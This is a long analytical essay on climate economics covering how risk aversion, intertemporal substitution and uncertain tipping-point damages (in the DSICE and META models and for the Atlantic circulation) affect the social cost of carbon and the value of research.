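Rennels, Errickson and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness to Model Uncertainties Drives More Rapid CO2 Emissions Reductions*, combined published components into 100 models, found the best policy for each, and tested every policy in every model. The policy with the smallest maximum regret ends net CO2 emissions by 2050 and limits peak warming to 2.2 degrees on average. A policy that treats the models as equally likely and maximizes average welfare ends emissions almost thirty years later. So the rule for handling uncertainty matters a lot here, even though risk added little to the SCC in several of the tipping models.

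The damage functions help to explain the contrast. Some of the 100 models assume that warming reduces output only in the year it occurs, while others assume that it slows growth and leaves a lasting loss. Because the models disagree in this way, emitting about 500 billion tons of carbon too much causes four times as much regret on average as emitting that much too little, and about 15 times as much in the worst case. A policy that minimizes average regret also reaches zero emissions in 2050, so the result does not come only from attention to the worst case.

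Rennels and colleagues did not include tipping points, and their policies do not change as knowledge improves. They suggest that refining estimates of damage and of future population, growth and emissions would affect the results most. Their ranking of topics by influence on policy resembles the one that Cai, Judd and Lontzek had hoped to obtain from DSICE, but it does not account for the cost of the research or its chances of success.

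## Market and survey evidence on how risk-averse society is

In the simulations, uncertainty about the loss after tipping adds almost nothing to the SCC when risk aversion γ is 2, but it can add more than $100 per tC when γ is 10. To compare these values, suppose a family can take a gamble with even odds of doubling its income for life or cutting it by a fixed percentage. The family accepts a possible cut of up to 33 percent if γ is 2, but only up to 7 percent if γ is 10.

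Few economists would have proposed a γ of 10 after watching families gamble. The value comes from the stock market.

### Why share returns are a puzzle

From 1889 to 2000, US shares returned an average of 7.9 percent a year after inflation, while a nearly riskless investment returned 1.0 percent. Economists call this gap the equity premium. Mehra (2003), in *The Equity Premium*, gives these figures and shows similar gaps in other rich countries in the late 20th century, from 3.3 percentage points in Japan to 6.6 in Germany.

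Shares are riskier than government bills, so investors want some compensation. In Lucas's model, however, the risk of a share matters only so far as its return moves together with consumption, and consumption does not move much. In the simplest version, dividends grow in step with consumption, and each year's growth is independent of the last. Then

equity premium ≈ γ × variance of consumption growth

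From 1889 to 1978, US consumption growth had a standard deviation of 3.6 percentage points and a variance of about 0.00125. With γ = 10, Mehra calculates an equity premium of 1.4 percentage points, but the actual premium in those years was 6.2 points. Matching it requires a γ of about 48. With that γ, the family would refuse the bet if it could lose more than 1.5 percent of its income.

A high γ also makes the predicted interest rate too high. Because standard preferences tie ψ to 1/γ, people with a high γ in a growing economy all want to borrow from their richer future, and the interest rate has to rise until they stop. At γ = 10, it rises to 12.7 percent. Keeping the safe rate at or below 4 percent limits γ to about 2.5, even if people have no impatience, and the equity premium is then only 0.3 points. Mehra and Edward Prescott put the maximum premium at 0.35 points when they first described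 the puzzle in 1985, as Siegel (2015) recounts in *Perspectives on the Equity Risk Premium*.

A γ of 48 can also fit the low safe interest rate, but only if people give next year's welfare about half the weight of this year's. The fit is fragile, because lowering γ from 48 to 47 would raise that rate by about four percentage points. Mehra considers γ "certainly less than 10" and writes that most studies put it close to 2.

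Epstein–Zin preferences solve only the interest rate problem. As long as growth is independent from year to year, the premium is still γ times a very small variance.

### Long-run growth risk

*Risks for the Long Run* (Bansal and Yaron, 2004) kept Epstein–Zin preferences but changed the risk. In its model, both the expected growth rate of consumption and the volatility of growth vary over time. Half of any change in the expected rate remains almost three years later. Such changes account for only 4.4 percent of the month-to-month variation in consumption growth, so they are hard to detect in the data. But a small decline that lasts for years adds up to a large loss of future consumption.

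When γ is greater than 1/ψ, bad news about future growth makes an extra dollar more valuable today, even if consumption has not yet changed. Share prices fall at the same moment, by roughly

(φ − 1/ψ)/(1 − κρ) × the fall in expected monthly growth

Here φ = 3, because expected dividend growth changes three times as much as expected consumption growth. The persistence ρ is 0.979 a month, and κ is a constant just below 1. If expected consumption growth falls by 0.01 percentage points a month, shares lose about 1 percent of their value when ψ is 1.5, but only about 0.4 percent when ψ is 0.5. Shares therefore lose value when people most want money, so investors demand a high return for holding them.

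The table compares the model, with ψ = 1.5, to US data since 1929.

| | US data | Model, γ = 7.5 | Model, γ = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equity premium | 6.3% | 4.0% | 6.8% |
| Safe interest rate | 0.9% | 1.4% | 0.9% |
| Volatility of share returns | 19.4% | 17.8% | 18.7% |
| Volatility of the safe rate | 1.0% | 0.4% | 0.6% |
| Share price divided by yearly dividend | 26.6 | 25.0 | 20.0 |

With γ = 10, the model comes close to matching the first three. Cai and colleagues took their main values of γ and ψ from this research.

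These two values fit share returns only when used together and with the drift in growth. In a version with constant volatility, γ = 10 and ψ = 1.5 give a premium of 4.2 percentage points. Lowering ψ to 0.5 reduces the premium to 1.2 points and raises the safe rate to 4.9 percent. Without the drift, the premium disappears. Bansal and Yaron tried γ values of 7.5 and 10 rather than estimating γ, citing Mehra and Prescott's view that 10 is about the highest reasonable value.

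Daniel and colleagues show how much the inferred γ depends on the assumed risk. They also match the equity premium, but without shocks to long-run growth, and they had to consider values of γ as high as 50, with ψ at 0.9. To be consistent, a climate model that takes γ = 10 from the stock market should therefore also include long-run growth risk, as some DSICE runs do. In the main case of those runs, the spread of possible damage adds at most $9 per tC to the social cost of carbon.

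### Doubts about the growth model

Beeler and Campbell (2011), in *The Long-Run Risks Model and Aggregate Asset Prices*, tested the long-run risks model against US data and found several failures. Since 1930, unusually fast or slow consumption growth has tended to reverse over the following years instead of persisting. If investors can see persistent changes in growth that the consumption data don't show, share prices should predict consumption growth, but they barely do. The model also implies that a 30-year inflation-protected bond yields 1.8 percentage points less than a short-term one, but Beeler and Campbell did not find this gap in the US market.

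Their most damaging criticism concerns ψ. If ψ is high, people readily shift consumption between dates, so consumption growth should rise noticeably when the interest rate does. In the data it hardly responds, and estimates of ψ from such data are far below 1. Bansal and Yaron had replied that changing volatility biases these estimates downward. Beeler and Campbell tested this by applying the usual statistical method to artificial data from the model, with ψ set to 1.5. When they used the safe interest rate, the typical estimate was 1.5 or higher, so the model in its original form does not produce enough bias to explain the low estimates from real data.

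*Publication Bias in Measuring Intertemporal Substitution* (Havranek 2013) collects 2,735 estimates of ψ from 169 studies. Researchers tend not to report negative or insignificant results, which raises the average estimate by about 0.5. After correcting for this, the average is zero in data on whole economies and 0.3 to 0.4 in data on individuals who own assets. Values above 0.8 do not fit most of the evidence. In DSICE, growth risk raises the SCC when ψ is 0.5 but lowers it when ψ is 1.5.

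### Rare disasters

Thomas Rietz in 1988 and Robert Barro in 2006 proposed a different source of risk: a small chance of an economic catastrophe, such as a depression or a war. Suppose that each year there is a probability p that consumption and shares both lose a fraction b of their value. An extra dollar is then worth (1 − b)^(−γ) times as much as before, and the pricing rule adds about

p × b × [(1 − b)^(−γ) − 1]

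to the equity premium. With a 2 percent chance of a 40 percent loss, this is 1.4 points at γ = 2 and 5.4 points at γ = 4. Ordinary fluctuations add another half a point at γ = 4, so the total is close to the 6.2 points that Mehra set out to explain.

How much of the equity premium disaster risk can explain depends on how severe the disasters are. In the Great Depression, US consumption fell by 18 percent in four years, and a 2 percent yearly chance of a loss that size adds only 0.4 percentage points to the premium when relative risk aversion is γ = 4. To explain the observed premium at that level of risk aversion, disaster models must therefore assume catastrophes worse than any the United States has had in the past century.

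A third approach, the habit model, lets γ vary, with people becoming more cautious as their consumption falls toward the level they are used to. Bansal, Gallant and Tauchen (2007) found that a model of this kind fits the data as well as one based on long-run growth risk. Koijen, Lustig and colleagues (2010), in *Long Run Risk, the Wealth-Consumption Ratio, and the Temporal Pricing of Risk*, report that habit and disaster models seem to match a similar set of facts. Share returns alone are therefore not enough to establish that γ is 10.

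### Estimates of γ

Economists also estimate γ by fitting the asset-pricing rule to data on consumption and returns. Elminejad, Havranek and Irsova (2022), in *People Are Less Risk-Averse than Economists Think*, gathered 1,021 such estimates from 92 studies, all of which separate γ from ψ. They also collected 446 values that modelers had assumed. The most common assumed value is 10, while the most common estimate is 1. Many modelers cite Mehra and Prescott for the 10, though the pair had offered it as an upper limit.

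Noisy studies tend to report the largest estimates of risk aversion, which suggests that researchers publish selectively. Elminejad and colleagues calculate that this exaggerates the average about sevenfold. The corrected average is 1 in economics journals and between 2 and 7 in finance journals, depending on the correction method. A γ of 5 is therefore plausible in finance, but 10 is above that range.

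I would not treat the correction as the last word.

The correction may go too far in finance. A study that explains share returns by ordinary fluctuations in consumption should find a very large γ, which is the equity premium puzzle, so some of what the correction removes may be real.

### Asking people directly

The largest survey of attitudes to risk covers about 80,000 people in 76 countries. Respondents rated their own willingness to take risks, then chose repeatedly between riskier and safer lotteries. The published data combine the answers into an index from −1.9 to 2.5, which ranks people by caution but does not measure γ. A similar index ranks them by patience.

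Dong, Tol and Wang (2025), in *The Weitzman premium on the social cost of carbon*, used the two indices to compute an SCC for each of 79,272 respondents. They needed each person's impatience ρ and the η of the DICE welfare formula, which together give a discount rate of ρ + ηg, where g is the growth rate of consumption. They rescaled the indices so that the 5th and 95th percentiles matched the answers of about 200 economists who had stated their preferred ρ and η in another survey. The general level of η, about 2.2 on average, therefore comes from the economists, and the public's answers determine only who is above or below it.

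The SCC is $5.40 per tC when calculated from average preferences, but the average of the individual SCCs is $30.50 per tC, or about $8.30 per ton of CO2, because a few very patient people have a very high SCC. For example, if two people discount at 1 and 9 percent a year, $100 of damage a century from now is worth $37 today to the first and one cent to the second, an average of about $18. At their average rate of 5 percent, the same damage is worth only 67 cents.

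This evidence does not measure what people would pay to avoid an uncertain loss. Dong and colleagues left uncertainty out of their model, so greater caution affects the SCC only by raising the discount rate, which lowers the SCC. Women in the survey are more cautious than men, so their average η is higher (2.5 compared with 2.0) and their average SCC is lower ($30 compared with $39 per tC). With Epstein–Zin preferences and a tipping point, the same caution could raise the SCC. Dong and colleagues also point out that the survey covers private choices, small lotteries and short periods, and that they cannot test whether the answers carry over to public decisions about the distant future.

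### Investors' preferences or ethical judgment

Even a perfect measurement of γ would not settle which value a government should use. Daniel, Litterman and Wagner want to price carbon like any other asset, with preferences inferred from market returns. From 1871 to 2012, US shares earned 6.4 percent a year and bonds 1.6 percent. Betting against shares, which insures against bad times, would therefore have cost 4.8 percent a year relative to bonds. Daniel and colleagues take this as evidence of how much society will pay for insurance, and Cai and colleagues make the same argument for DSICE. On this view, a government that used a lower γ than market returns imply would buy less protection against climate risk than its citizens buy against other risks.

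In a 2006 review for the British government, the economist Nicholas Stern instead treated impatience and η as ethical judgments about how to weigh the welfare of different generations. He chose an η of 1 and almost no impatience. Nordhaus objected that these values imply a return on capital far below what people actually earn.

Stern's choice produced a high SCC only because it gave so much weight to the future. Under standard preferences it also sets γ to 1, and at that value the spread of tipping damage hardly matters. Ethical arguments for η concern fairness between richer and poorer generations, so they do not establish how cautious a government should be about risk. When Epstein–Zin preferences separate η from γ, γ has to be justified separately.

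Markets are a questionable guide because they give more weight to people with more money. Dong and colleagues compared several ways of combining national preferences. Their SCC is $30.50 per tC if every person counts equally, $43 if countries count in proportion to their output, and $55 if a dollar counts for more in a poor country. None of these methods includes the preferences of future generations. Share prices also reflect risks to investors' own consumption, while most of the damage from losing an ice sheet would fall on people born later. And a planner who adopts γ = 10 and ψ = 1.5 would pay for early news even when nobody can act on it. That preference is understandable in a nervous investor but harder to defend as public policy.

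The choice between the two views also affects how to treat disagreement about γ, as it does for the discount rate. If the right discount rate is a fact about the world, as Mark Freeman and Ben Groom suggested it is under one interpretation, many experts' estimates together give a much more accurate figure than any single estimate. But if it is a value judgment, asking more people does not resolve the disagreement.

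### Which values the evidence supports

| Evidence | γ | ψ |
|---|---|---|
| Standard preferences fitted to US share returns | 48 | 0.02 |
| Mehra's reading of earlier studies | about 2 | 0.5, if preferences are standard |
| Bansal and Yaron, long-run growth risk | 10 | 1.5 |
| Daniel and colleagues, without growth shocks | up to 50 | 0.9 |
| Rare disasters, in the example above | about 4 | not determined |
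| Elminejad and colleagues, economics journals | 1 | not estimated |
| Elminejad and colleagues, finance journals | 2 to 7 | not estimated |
| Havranek | not estimated | 0 for whole economies, 0.3 to 0.4 for asset owners |
| Dong and colleagues | not measured | about 0.45, from η = 2.2 |
| Stern's ethical choice | 1 | 1 |

Apart from the models built to match share returns, most of the evidence puts γ between 1 and 7 and ψ below 1. In the simplified tipping model, the widest spread from the 2015 simulations raises L, the welfare loss per unit of tipping probability, by 2 percent at γ = 1, 11 percent at γ = 4, 23 percent at γ = 7 and 39 percent at γ = 10. The narrower spread in the main case raises L by 3 percent at γ = 5 and 7 percent at γ = 10.

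## Expert judgement and physical modelling of how bad tipping would be

In the main case of DSICE, tipping eventually reduces output by 2.26, 5 or 7.74 percent. Cai and colleagues describe their main parameter values as roughly the average of opinions in the literature, and none of these three figures was measured. Their calibration appendix cites sources for the odds and duration of tipping, but none for the relative spread q of 0.2.

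The guesses that economists had published by 2015, from about 5 to 30 percent of output, provide a rough check on the main case. If every value in that range is equally likely, the mean is 17.5 percent and q is 0.17. The q of 0.2 therefore roughly matches the disagreement among economists, but the main case's mean loss is at the bottom of their range. Cai and colleagues chose this low mean deliberately. They call their assumptions "rather conservative" and criticize earlier models in which a loss of 15 percent or more occurs within a year.

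The range of economists' guesses about tipping damage is weak evidence because economists often borrow figures from one another. Asking experts systematically, or modelling the physical changes and their costs, could provide better evidence.

### What surveys of experts measure

In an expert elicitation, researchers interview specialists one by one with a fixed set of questions. They define an event precisely, such as the start of irreversible melting in Greenland, and ask for its probability under a given path of warming. Many specialists are unwilling to name a single number, so the researchers may ask for a lower and an upper bound.

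Elmar Kriegler and colleagues used such bounds in 2009, when they asked 43 scientists about the five systems that Cai, Lenton and Lontzek later put into DSICE. From the answers they calculated that the chance of tipping one or more of the five is at least 16 percent if the world warms by 2 to 4 degrees above its 2000 level, and at least 56 percent if it warms by more. In 2007 Kirsten Zickfeld and colleagues interviewed 12 climate scientists about the Atlantic circulation alone. Assuming four degrees of warming by 2100, eight saw a real chance of triggering a collapse, and three of them put it above 40 percent.

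Both surveys collected experts' probabilities of tipping, not estimates of economic damage. Zickfeld and colleagues also asked about consequences, but only physical ones such as changes in temperature, rainfall and sea level. The surveys therefore cannot support any particular spread of J, the share of output lost. Cai and colleagues averaged experts' tipping probabilities to set the hazard rate in DSICE, which removes the disagreement among the experts. They argue that averaging is acceptable because society has to act on its present beliefs, however imprecise.

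In a 1994 survey, Nordhaus asked 19 economists, other social scientists and natural scientists about the economic losses from warming. For three degrees of warming by 2090, the average estimate was a loss of 3.6 percent of world output, and estimates ranged from zero to 21 percent. Even if everyone but the most pessimistic respondent had given the same estimate, q would be at least 1.3, more than six times its value in the main case of DSICE. The natural scientists expected far greater losses than the mainstream economists did.

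The survey is old and small, and it covered warming in general rather than the loss from the collapse of one particular system. Still, it is the closest of the three to the input DSICE requires, and it suggests that informed people disagree about damage far more than a q of 0.2 implies.

Scientists have also become more worried about the thresholds. In the Global Tipping Points Report 2025, 160 contributors from 23 countries conclude that warm-water coral reefs are already crossing their tipping point at 1.4 degrees of warming, and that parts of the polar ice sheets may also have crossed theirs, which would commit the world to several meters of sea-level rise. Once a system has tipped, the SCC no longer includes the value of preventing that tipping.

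### Eight tipping points in one model

The alternative to asking experts is to model each physical change and estimate the economic damage it causes. Dietz, Rising and colleagues (2021), in *Economic impacts of tipping points in the climate system*, found 52 papers that model the economics of at least one tipping point. Only 21 represent the physical process, even in simplified form. The rest assume an arbitrary cut in output or welfare, or a sudden jump in the climate's sensitivity to carbon. DSICE's J is likewise an assumed cut in output.

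Dietz and colleagues rebuilt the physical components from this literature and joined them in an integrated assessment model, META (Model for Economic Tipping Point Analysis). Some components describe a gradual process, such as the thawing of frozen soil. In others, a tipping event can occur in any period with a probability that rises with temperature, as in DSICE. The components change greenhouse gas concentrations, temperature, sea level or, for the Indian monsoon, national income directly. META then converts these changes into losses for each country. It takes emissions from a fixed scenario, so no planner cuts them in response to the risk of tipping.

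The table shows how much each tipping point changes the average SCC over 10,000 runs with randomly drawn parameters.

| Tipping point | Change in SCC |
|---|---|
| Release of methane from the sea floor | +13.1% |
| Thawing permafrost | +8.4% |
| West Antarctic ice sheet | +2.9% |
| Greenland ice sheet | +1.8% |
| Indian summer monsoon | +1.3% |
| Amazon dieback | +0.1% |
| Slowdown of the Atlantic circulation | −1.4% |
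| Loss of Arctic sea ice and snow | −1.7% |
| All eight together | +24.5% |

In META, the tipping points together raise the SCC by about 25 percent, from $52 to $65 per ton of CO2, or from $191 to $238 per tC. In DSICE's main case, tipping doubles the SCC. Much of this gap comes from preferences. META's main version has an η of 1.5, which implies a ψ of 0.67. With a ψ and a γ of 0.5, DSICE's main tipping case raises the SCC by 30 percent, from $37 to $48 per tC. The two models agree fairly well on the average harm, although DSICE assumes a loss and META builds it up from physical changes.

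META's results are also skewed, unlike the three evenly spaced losses in DSICE. In the main version, the median increase in the SCC is 18.8 percent, but in one run in 200 the increase exceeds 132 percent. Dietz and colleagues also ran a broader analysis that varies the emissions scenario, the discount rate, the methane release and the way damage accumulates. There the average increase is 42.8 percent, with a 95 percent range from −0.3 to +186 percent, and the SCC at least doubles in about a tenth of the runs. This one-in-ten chance and the 25 percent increase, which people often quote together, come from different sets of runs.

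The skew matters because people are averse to risk. When Dietz and colleagues raise η from 1.5 to 2, the average increase in the SCC rises from 24.5 to 58.2 percent, while the median is only 22.0 percent. They attribute the jump to a small number of very bad runs, which weigh heavily when people are more averse to risk. Under META's standard preferences, an η of 2 means a γ of 2, and at that γ the spread of J hardly affects the SCC in DSICE. A long tail can therefore matter even at a moderate γ.

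The largest uncertainty in the table is how much methane the sea floor would release, which adds between 4.1 and 49.2 percent to the SCC depending on the scenario. For the ice sheets, *Economic impacts of melting of the Antarctic Ice Sheet*, a later application of META, draws each country's costs from a range. The upper end assumes that nobody protects the coast, and the lower end assumes the cheapest combination of protection and retreat. The spread of damage therefore depends on the ice and on how coastal societies respond, and glaciologists cannot resolve how societies will respond.

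META's tipping points reduce average consumption by about 1 percent at three degrees of warming and 1.4 percent at six, and by more than 4 percent in some runs. These figures cannot be used directly as J in DSICE, because they average over runs in which some systems never tip, whereas J is the loss once tipping has happened. They compare better with DSICE's expected loss. A 25 percent chance that tipping starts before 2150, multiplied by a loss of 5 percent, gives an expected loss of 1.25 percent of output.

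### The dispute over META

Keen, Lenton and colleagues criticised these results in 2022 in *Estimates of economic and environmental damages from tipping points cannot be reconciled*. Lenton had supplied the probabilities behind DSICE's hazard rate. They point out that the earth was last six degrees warmer about 40 million years ago, and find it inconceivable that crossing every tipping point on the way to that temperature would reduce consumption by only 1.4 percent.

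Keen and colleagues also object to a formula that META uses, in one sensitivity test, for harm to things without a market price, such as ecosystems. The formula sets this harm at 2 percent of income for 2.5 degrees of warming and increases it with the square of the warming. They trace the 2 percent to environmental spending in the mid-1990s, when the world had warmed by only half a degree. If the harm is 2 percent at half a degree, the formula gives a total loss at about 3.5 degrees.

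Dietz, Rising and colleagues (2022), in *Reply to Keen et al*, answer that the 1.4 percent is only the extra loss from tipping points, on top of a much larger loss from warming itself. They are right, which greatly weakens the comparison with the distant past. They add that most of their analysis does not use the formula for non-market harm, and that the critics' version treats all US environmental spending in the 1990s as spending on climate change. Including the original formula raises the effect of tipping points only from 24.5 to 26.9 percent.

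The critics have a stronger case about what META leaves out. Amazon dieback adds almost nothing to the SCC because the model counts only the carbon released, about five years of current emissions, and ignores lost species and any other harm from losing the forest. Dietz and colleagues accept that such omissions probably make most of their numbers too low. Their reply does not discuss the result that Keen and colleagues found hardest to believe, that a weaker Atlantic circulation makes the world better off.

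### The Atlantic circulation: a loss or a gain?

The Atlantic Meridional Overturning Circulation carries warm surface water north, where it cools, sinks and flows back south at depth. According to the Global Tipping Points Report 2025, it could collapse at less than two degrees of warming, which would undermine food and water security around the world and bring severe winters to northwestern Europe. The threshold is very uncertain. A 2022 study cited in Mother Jones' *Why Describing Climate Shifts as “Tipping Points” May Backfire* placed it between 1.4 and 8 degrees.

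Cai, Lenton and Lontzek assumed that a collapse would cost 15 percent of world output. Anthoff, Estrada and Tol (2016), in *Shutting Down the Thermohaline Circulation*, found that a slowdown of the circulation would have modest, mostly positive effects. In the three climate models they considered, the slowdown cools the world by less than greenhouse gases warm it, so most countries would warm more slowly instead of becoming colder than today.

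They fitted a line to 27 published estimates of climate damage on each side of an ideal temperature, which is one degree of warming for the world as a whole. Each degree above it lowers income by 1.4 percent, so the loss at three degrees is 2.8 percent. If a weaker current kept the world half a degree cooler, the loss would be 2.1 percent, a gain of 0.7 percentage points. META reproduces the gain with a different damage function. The SCC falls by between 0.7 and 5.7 percent. Counterintuitively, it falls more when the circulation slows more, and the largest fall occurs when the circulation slows by two thirds.

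This happens because both models count only the effect on temperature. Schaumann and Alastrué de Asenjo (2025), in *Weakening AMOC reduces ocean carbon uptake*, added the effect on carbon. The sinking water takes CO2 down with it, so a weaker current leaves more in the air. To measure this, they added fresh water to the North Atlantic in a climate model, which makes the surface water lighter and slows the sinking. They also switched off the warming effect of CO2, so that only the current could change the ocean's uptake. The loss of uptake was roughly proportional to the slowdown. If the flow falls from 19 to 10 million cubic meters per second, the ocean absorbs about 0.2 billion tons less carbon a year.

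They then ran META with the slowdowns that seven climate models project, which range from 20 to 50 percent by 2100. The reduced carbon uptake raises the SCC by 0.5 to 1.63 percent. This increase is about as large as the gain from cooling, so it could turn the total effect from a benefit into a cost. None of the seven projections includes a full collapse, which would have larger effects.

Work from 2026 does not settle whether an AMOC collapse raises or lowers the SCC. Hansen, Alastrué de Asenjo and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the effect of AMOC-induced temperature patterns*, corrected for the weakening already built into META's temperature projections. They still find that the temperature changes lower the SCC, but only because the world as a whole is cooler, while the uneven pattern of the changes raises it. A collapse may also release carbon stored in the Southern Ocean. The Potsdam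 Institute for Climate Impact Research's *AMOC collapse could turn Southern Ocean into carbon source* (2026) puts the resulting warming at 0.2 degrees over hundreds of years. At a loss of 1.4 percent of income per degree, that would cost about 0.3 percent of income.

None of these estimates includes changes in rainfall, storms or sea level. The *AI-Assisted Scientific Assessment* (2026), a climate review that researchers produced with the help of AI, cites an estimate that a collapse could cut the share of Great Britain's land suitable for crops from 32 to 7 percent by drying the climate. This would cost farming hundreds of millions of pounds a year, at most a few hundredths of 1 percent of British output. Farming is a small part of a rich economy, so even a drastic loss of farmland looks minor at today's food prices. If harvests failed in several regions at once, prices would rise and the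 same loss of land would cost far more.

### How the assumed spread compares

The published figures for the Atlantic allow a rough calculation of a mean and a q. It is only an illustration, because no study has estimated the full economic loss from a collapse with a range of uncertainty. Suppose three outcomes are equally likely:

- a gain of 1 percent of output, to represent the studies that count only temperature
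- a loss of 4.5 percent, the upper limit in an earlier model of an Atlantic collapse
- a loss of 15 percent, as Cai, Lenton and Lontzek assume

The mean loss is 6.2 percent, close to the 5 percent in DSICE's main case. The variance is 0.0044. The value of q is 1.2, six times the main-case value and three times the largest value in the simulations. The table shows how much such spreads raise L, the welfare loss per unit of tipping probability, compared with a known loss of the same average size. The last row adds a hypothetical 5 percent chance of losing 40 percent of output, to represent the catastrophic fall in food production that Keen and colleagues consider possible.

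| Losses | Mean | q | Increase in L, γ = 5 | Increase in L, γ = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DSICE, main case | 5% | 0.2 | 3% | 7% |
| DSICE, widest case | 10% | 0.4 | 15% | 39% |
| Economists' guesses by 2015, 5 to 30% | 17.5% | 0.17 | 15% | 49% |
| Atlantic illustration | 6.2% | 1.2 | 24% | 61% |
| Atlantic illustration with a 5% chance of losing 40% | 7.9% | 1.6 | 75% | 460% |

On these figures, the effect of uncertain damage is several times larger than in the main case of DSICE. The size of the gap depends mostly on the worst outcome. Adding the 40 percent loss raises q only from 1.2 to 1.6 but triples the effect at γ = 5.

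The relative spread, q, is also a poor measure when people disagree about whether the outcome is a loss or a gain. Suppose the 15 percent loss has a probability of 10 percent and the other two outcomes have 45 percent each. The variance falls by half, but the mean falls to 3.1 percent, so q doubles to 2.4. If the gains and losses balanced exactly, q would be infinite. For the Atlantic, the variance and the worst plausible loss are more informative than q.

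The three Atlantic figures differ mainly because economists count different effects, so better ocean models alone would not reconcile them. On the physical side, the Tipping Points Modelling Intercomparison Project runs the same experiments in many climate models, and its first multi-model results were on the program of Future Earth's *Climate Modeling and Tipping Points* webinar. *Quantifying AMOC Uncertainty in European Climate Damage Projections* (Schaumann, 2026) sets out a method for dividing the uncertainty about European damage among emissions, climate models, damage functions and the Atlantic circulation. If most of that uncertainty comes from the damage functions, a precise forecast of the circulation would barely narrow the range of losses.

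## Theory: what research is worth when damages are uncertain

The benefit of a study comes from the better decisions it allows. A better forecast of the Atlantic circulation would not change what a collapse would cost. People would only learn the cost sooner, and the news could be good or bad. Cai and colleagues suggested that the fall in the social cost of carbon (SCC) as the spread of possible damage shrinks could show which studies are worth funding, but that fall is a change in a price and does not measure the benefit of better decisions.

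### A carbon price before and after the news

Suppose the damage from a tipping point is equally likely to be mild or severe, and the right carbon price is $60 per ton of CO2 if it is mild and $140 if it is severe. The average is $100, but a government that has to act before it knows sets a price of $110. The extra $10 is a risk premium. People are poorer in the severe case, so a dollar of avoided harm is worth more to them then, and the government gives that case a weight of 0.625 and the mild case 0.375, instead of 0.5 each (0.375 × 60 + 0.625 × 140 = 110). These weights mean that a dollar is worth two thirds more in the severe case. With a risk aversion γ of 10, this happens when consumption is only about 5 percent lower.

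Now suppose a study settles the question before the government sets the price. The price is then $60 or $140. Learning lowers the price by $10 on average, from $110 to $100, but half the time it raises the price by $30.

The value of the study also depends on how emitters respond to the carbon price. Suppose the cost of avoiding one more ton starts at zero and rises by $10 for each billion tons cut in a year. Emitters cut until avoiding another ton would cost as much as the carbon price.

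| | Mild damage | Severe damage |
|---|---|---|
| Right price per ton of CO2 | $60 | $140 |
| Right cut, billion tons a year | 6 | 14 |
| Cut at a price of $110, billion tons a year | 11 | 11 |
| Loss from setting $110, per year | $125 billion | $45 billion |
| Weight | 0.375 | 0.625 |

If the damage is mild, the price of $110 causes five billion tons of unnecessary cuts. These cuts cost between $60 and $110 a ton but prevent only $60 of harm a ton, so the average waste is $25 a ton, or $125 billion. If the damage is severe, emitters fail to make three billion tons of cuts that would have cost between $110 and $140 a ton and prevented $140 of harm a ton. The average loss is $15 a ton, or $45 billion. With the weights for mild and severe damage, knowing the damage before setting the price is worth 0.375 × 125 + 0.625 × 45, or about $75 billion a year. A study that revealed the damage ten years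 earlier would be worth about $650 billion today at a discount rate of 3 percent.

This calculation leaves out the $10 fall in the carbon price. A lower price is not in itself a gain for society, since the government loses what emitters save. The severe finding saves $45 billion even though it raises the price.

Without risk aversion, research is valuable even though it does not lower the average carbon price. The government gives each case a weight of 0.5 and sets a price of $100 before it knows which case is true. The average price after the study is also $100. But without the study, emitters would cut 10 billion tons, which is four billion too many or four billion too few. The loss is $80 billion either way, so knowing first is worth $80 billion a year.

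A study can also lower the SCC on average and still be worth nothing. Suppose only five billion tons of emissions are left, and any price above $50 eliminates them. Prices of $60, $110 and $140 then all have the same effect. The study lowers the SCC by $10 on average, but emissions are the same with or without it.

In DSICE's main case with tipping and certain growth, emissions have a slightly above 75 percent chance of reaching zero by 2125. Once emissions are zero, a better estimate of the post-tipping damage level J can no longer change how much emitters cut. It could still help a government decide whether to remove carbon from the air, which Cai and colleagues expect may become competitive once cuts reach their limit.

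### Information pays when it changes a decision

The $80 billion follows from a simple formula. If the price is wrong by d dollars and the cost of cutting rises by s dollars per billion tons, emitters cut d/s billion tons too much or too little. The average loss on those tons is d/2 dollars each, which makes d²/(2s) billion dollars. For a society without risk aversion, the average of d² is the variance of the price that the government would set after learning. So

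value of information = variance of the price after learning / (2s)

In the example the variance is 40² = 1,600 and s is 10, so the study is worth $80 billion. Cai and colleagues were therefore right to connect the value of research with a variance, but the relevant variance is that of the price research would lead to, and its effect on welfare depends on the cost of cutting emissions. If clean technology halves s to $5, emitters respond twice as much to the price, and the same study is worth $160 billion. The slope of the SCC against the variance of J does not show how strongly emitters respond to the price.

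Most studies shift the odds of mild or severe damage without settling which is true. Suppose a study is right three times out of four. If it finds that damage is mild, the government sets a price of 0.75 × 60 + 0.25 × 140 = $80, and if it finds that damage is severe, $120. The variance of the price is 400, and the study is worth $20 billion a year, a quarter of the value of certainty. A study that is right six times out of ten moves the price only to $92 or $108 and is worth $3 billion.

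A valuable finding can also increase uncertainty. Suppose experts put the chance of severe damage at 10 percent, and a government without risk aversion sets a carbon price of $68. If new evidence raises the chance to 50 percent, the right price becomes $100, and moving to it is worth about $51 billion a year. The variance of the right price also rises, from 576 to 1,600. Anyone who judged research by whether it narrowed the spread would count this finding as a failure, although the variance cannot rise when averaged over everything a study might find.

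### Why the average price need not fall

In the worked example, the price falls on average because a dollar is worth more when the damage is severe. This effect nearly disappears in the simplified tipping model because society pays for emission cuts before tipping, when its consumption is almost the same whatever J turns out to be. The price under uncertainty is therefore close to the plain average of the prices that society would set for each possible J if it knew J in advance.

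Uncertainty about the damage still raises the SCC. The DSICE simulations showed that the SCC increases faster and faster as known damage grows, so the average of the SCCs for each possible loss is higher than the SCC for the average loss. A study that settles how large the loss is would change the SCC to the value for that loss, but the average SCC over the study's possible findings is about the same as the SCC before the study.

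A rough calculation for a fast loss with a relative spread q of 0.4 (λ = 0.0025, five years, ψ = 1.5, γ = 10) suggests that settling J would leave the SCC about the same on average. The possible losses are 2.25, 10 and 17.75 percent. The SCC is $94 per tC without tipping and $364 for a known loss of 10 percent. The $270 due to tipping should change roughly in proportion to L, the welfare loss per unit of tipping probability, which gives an SCC of $133, $364 or $914 per tC, depending on the finding. The average is $470, close to the $467 that Cai and colleagues computed for a planner who does not know the loss. They did not run the model with a known loss of 17.75 percent, so the $914 is an extrapolation. The SCC would fall by $103, as it does in the model when q drops from 0.4 to zero, only if the study found a loss of exactly 10 percent.

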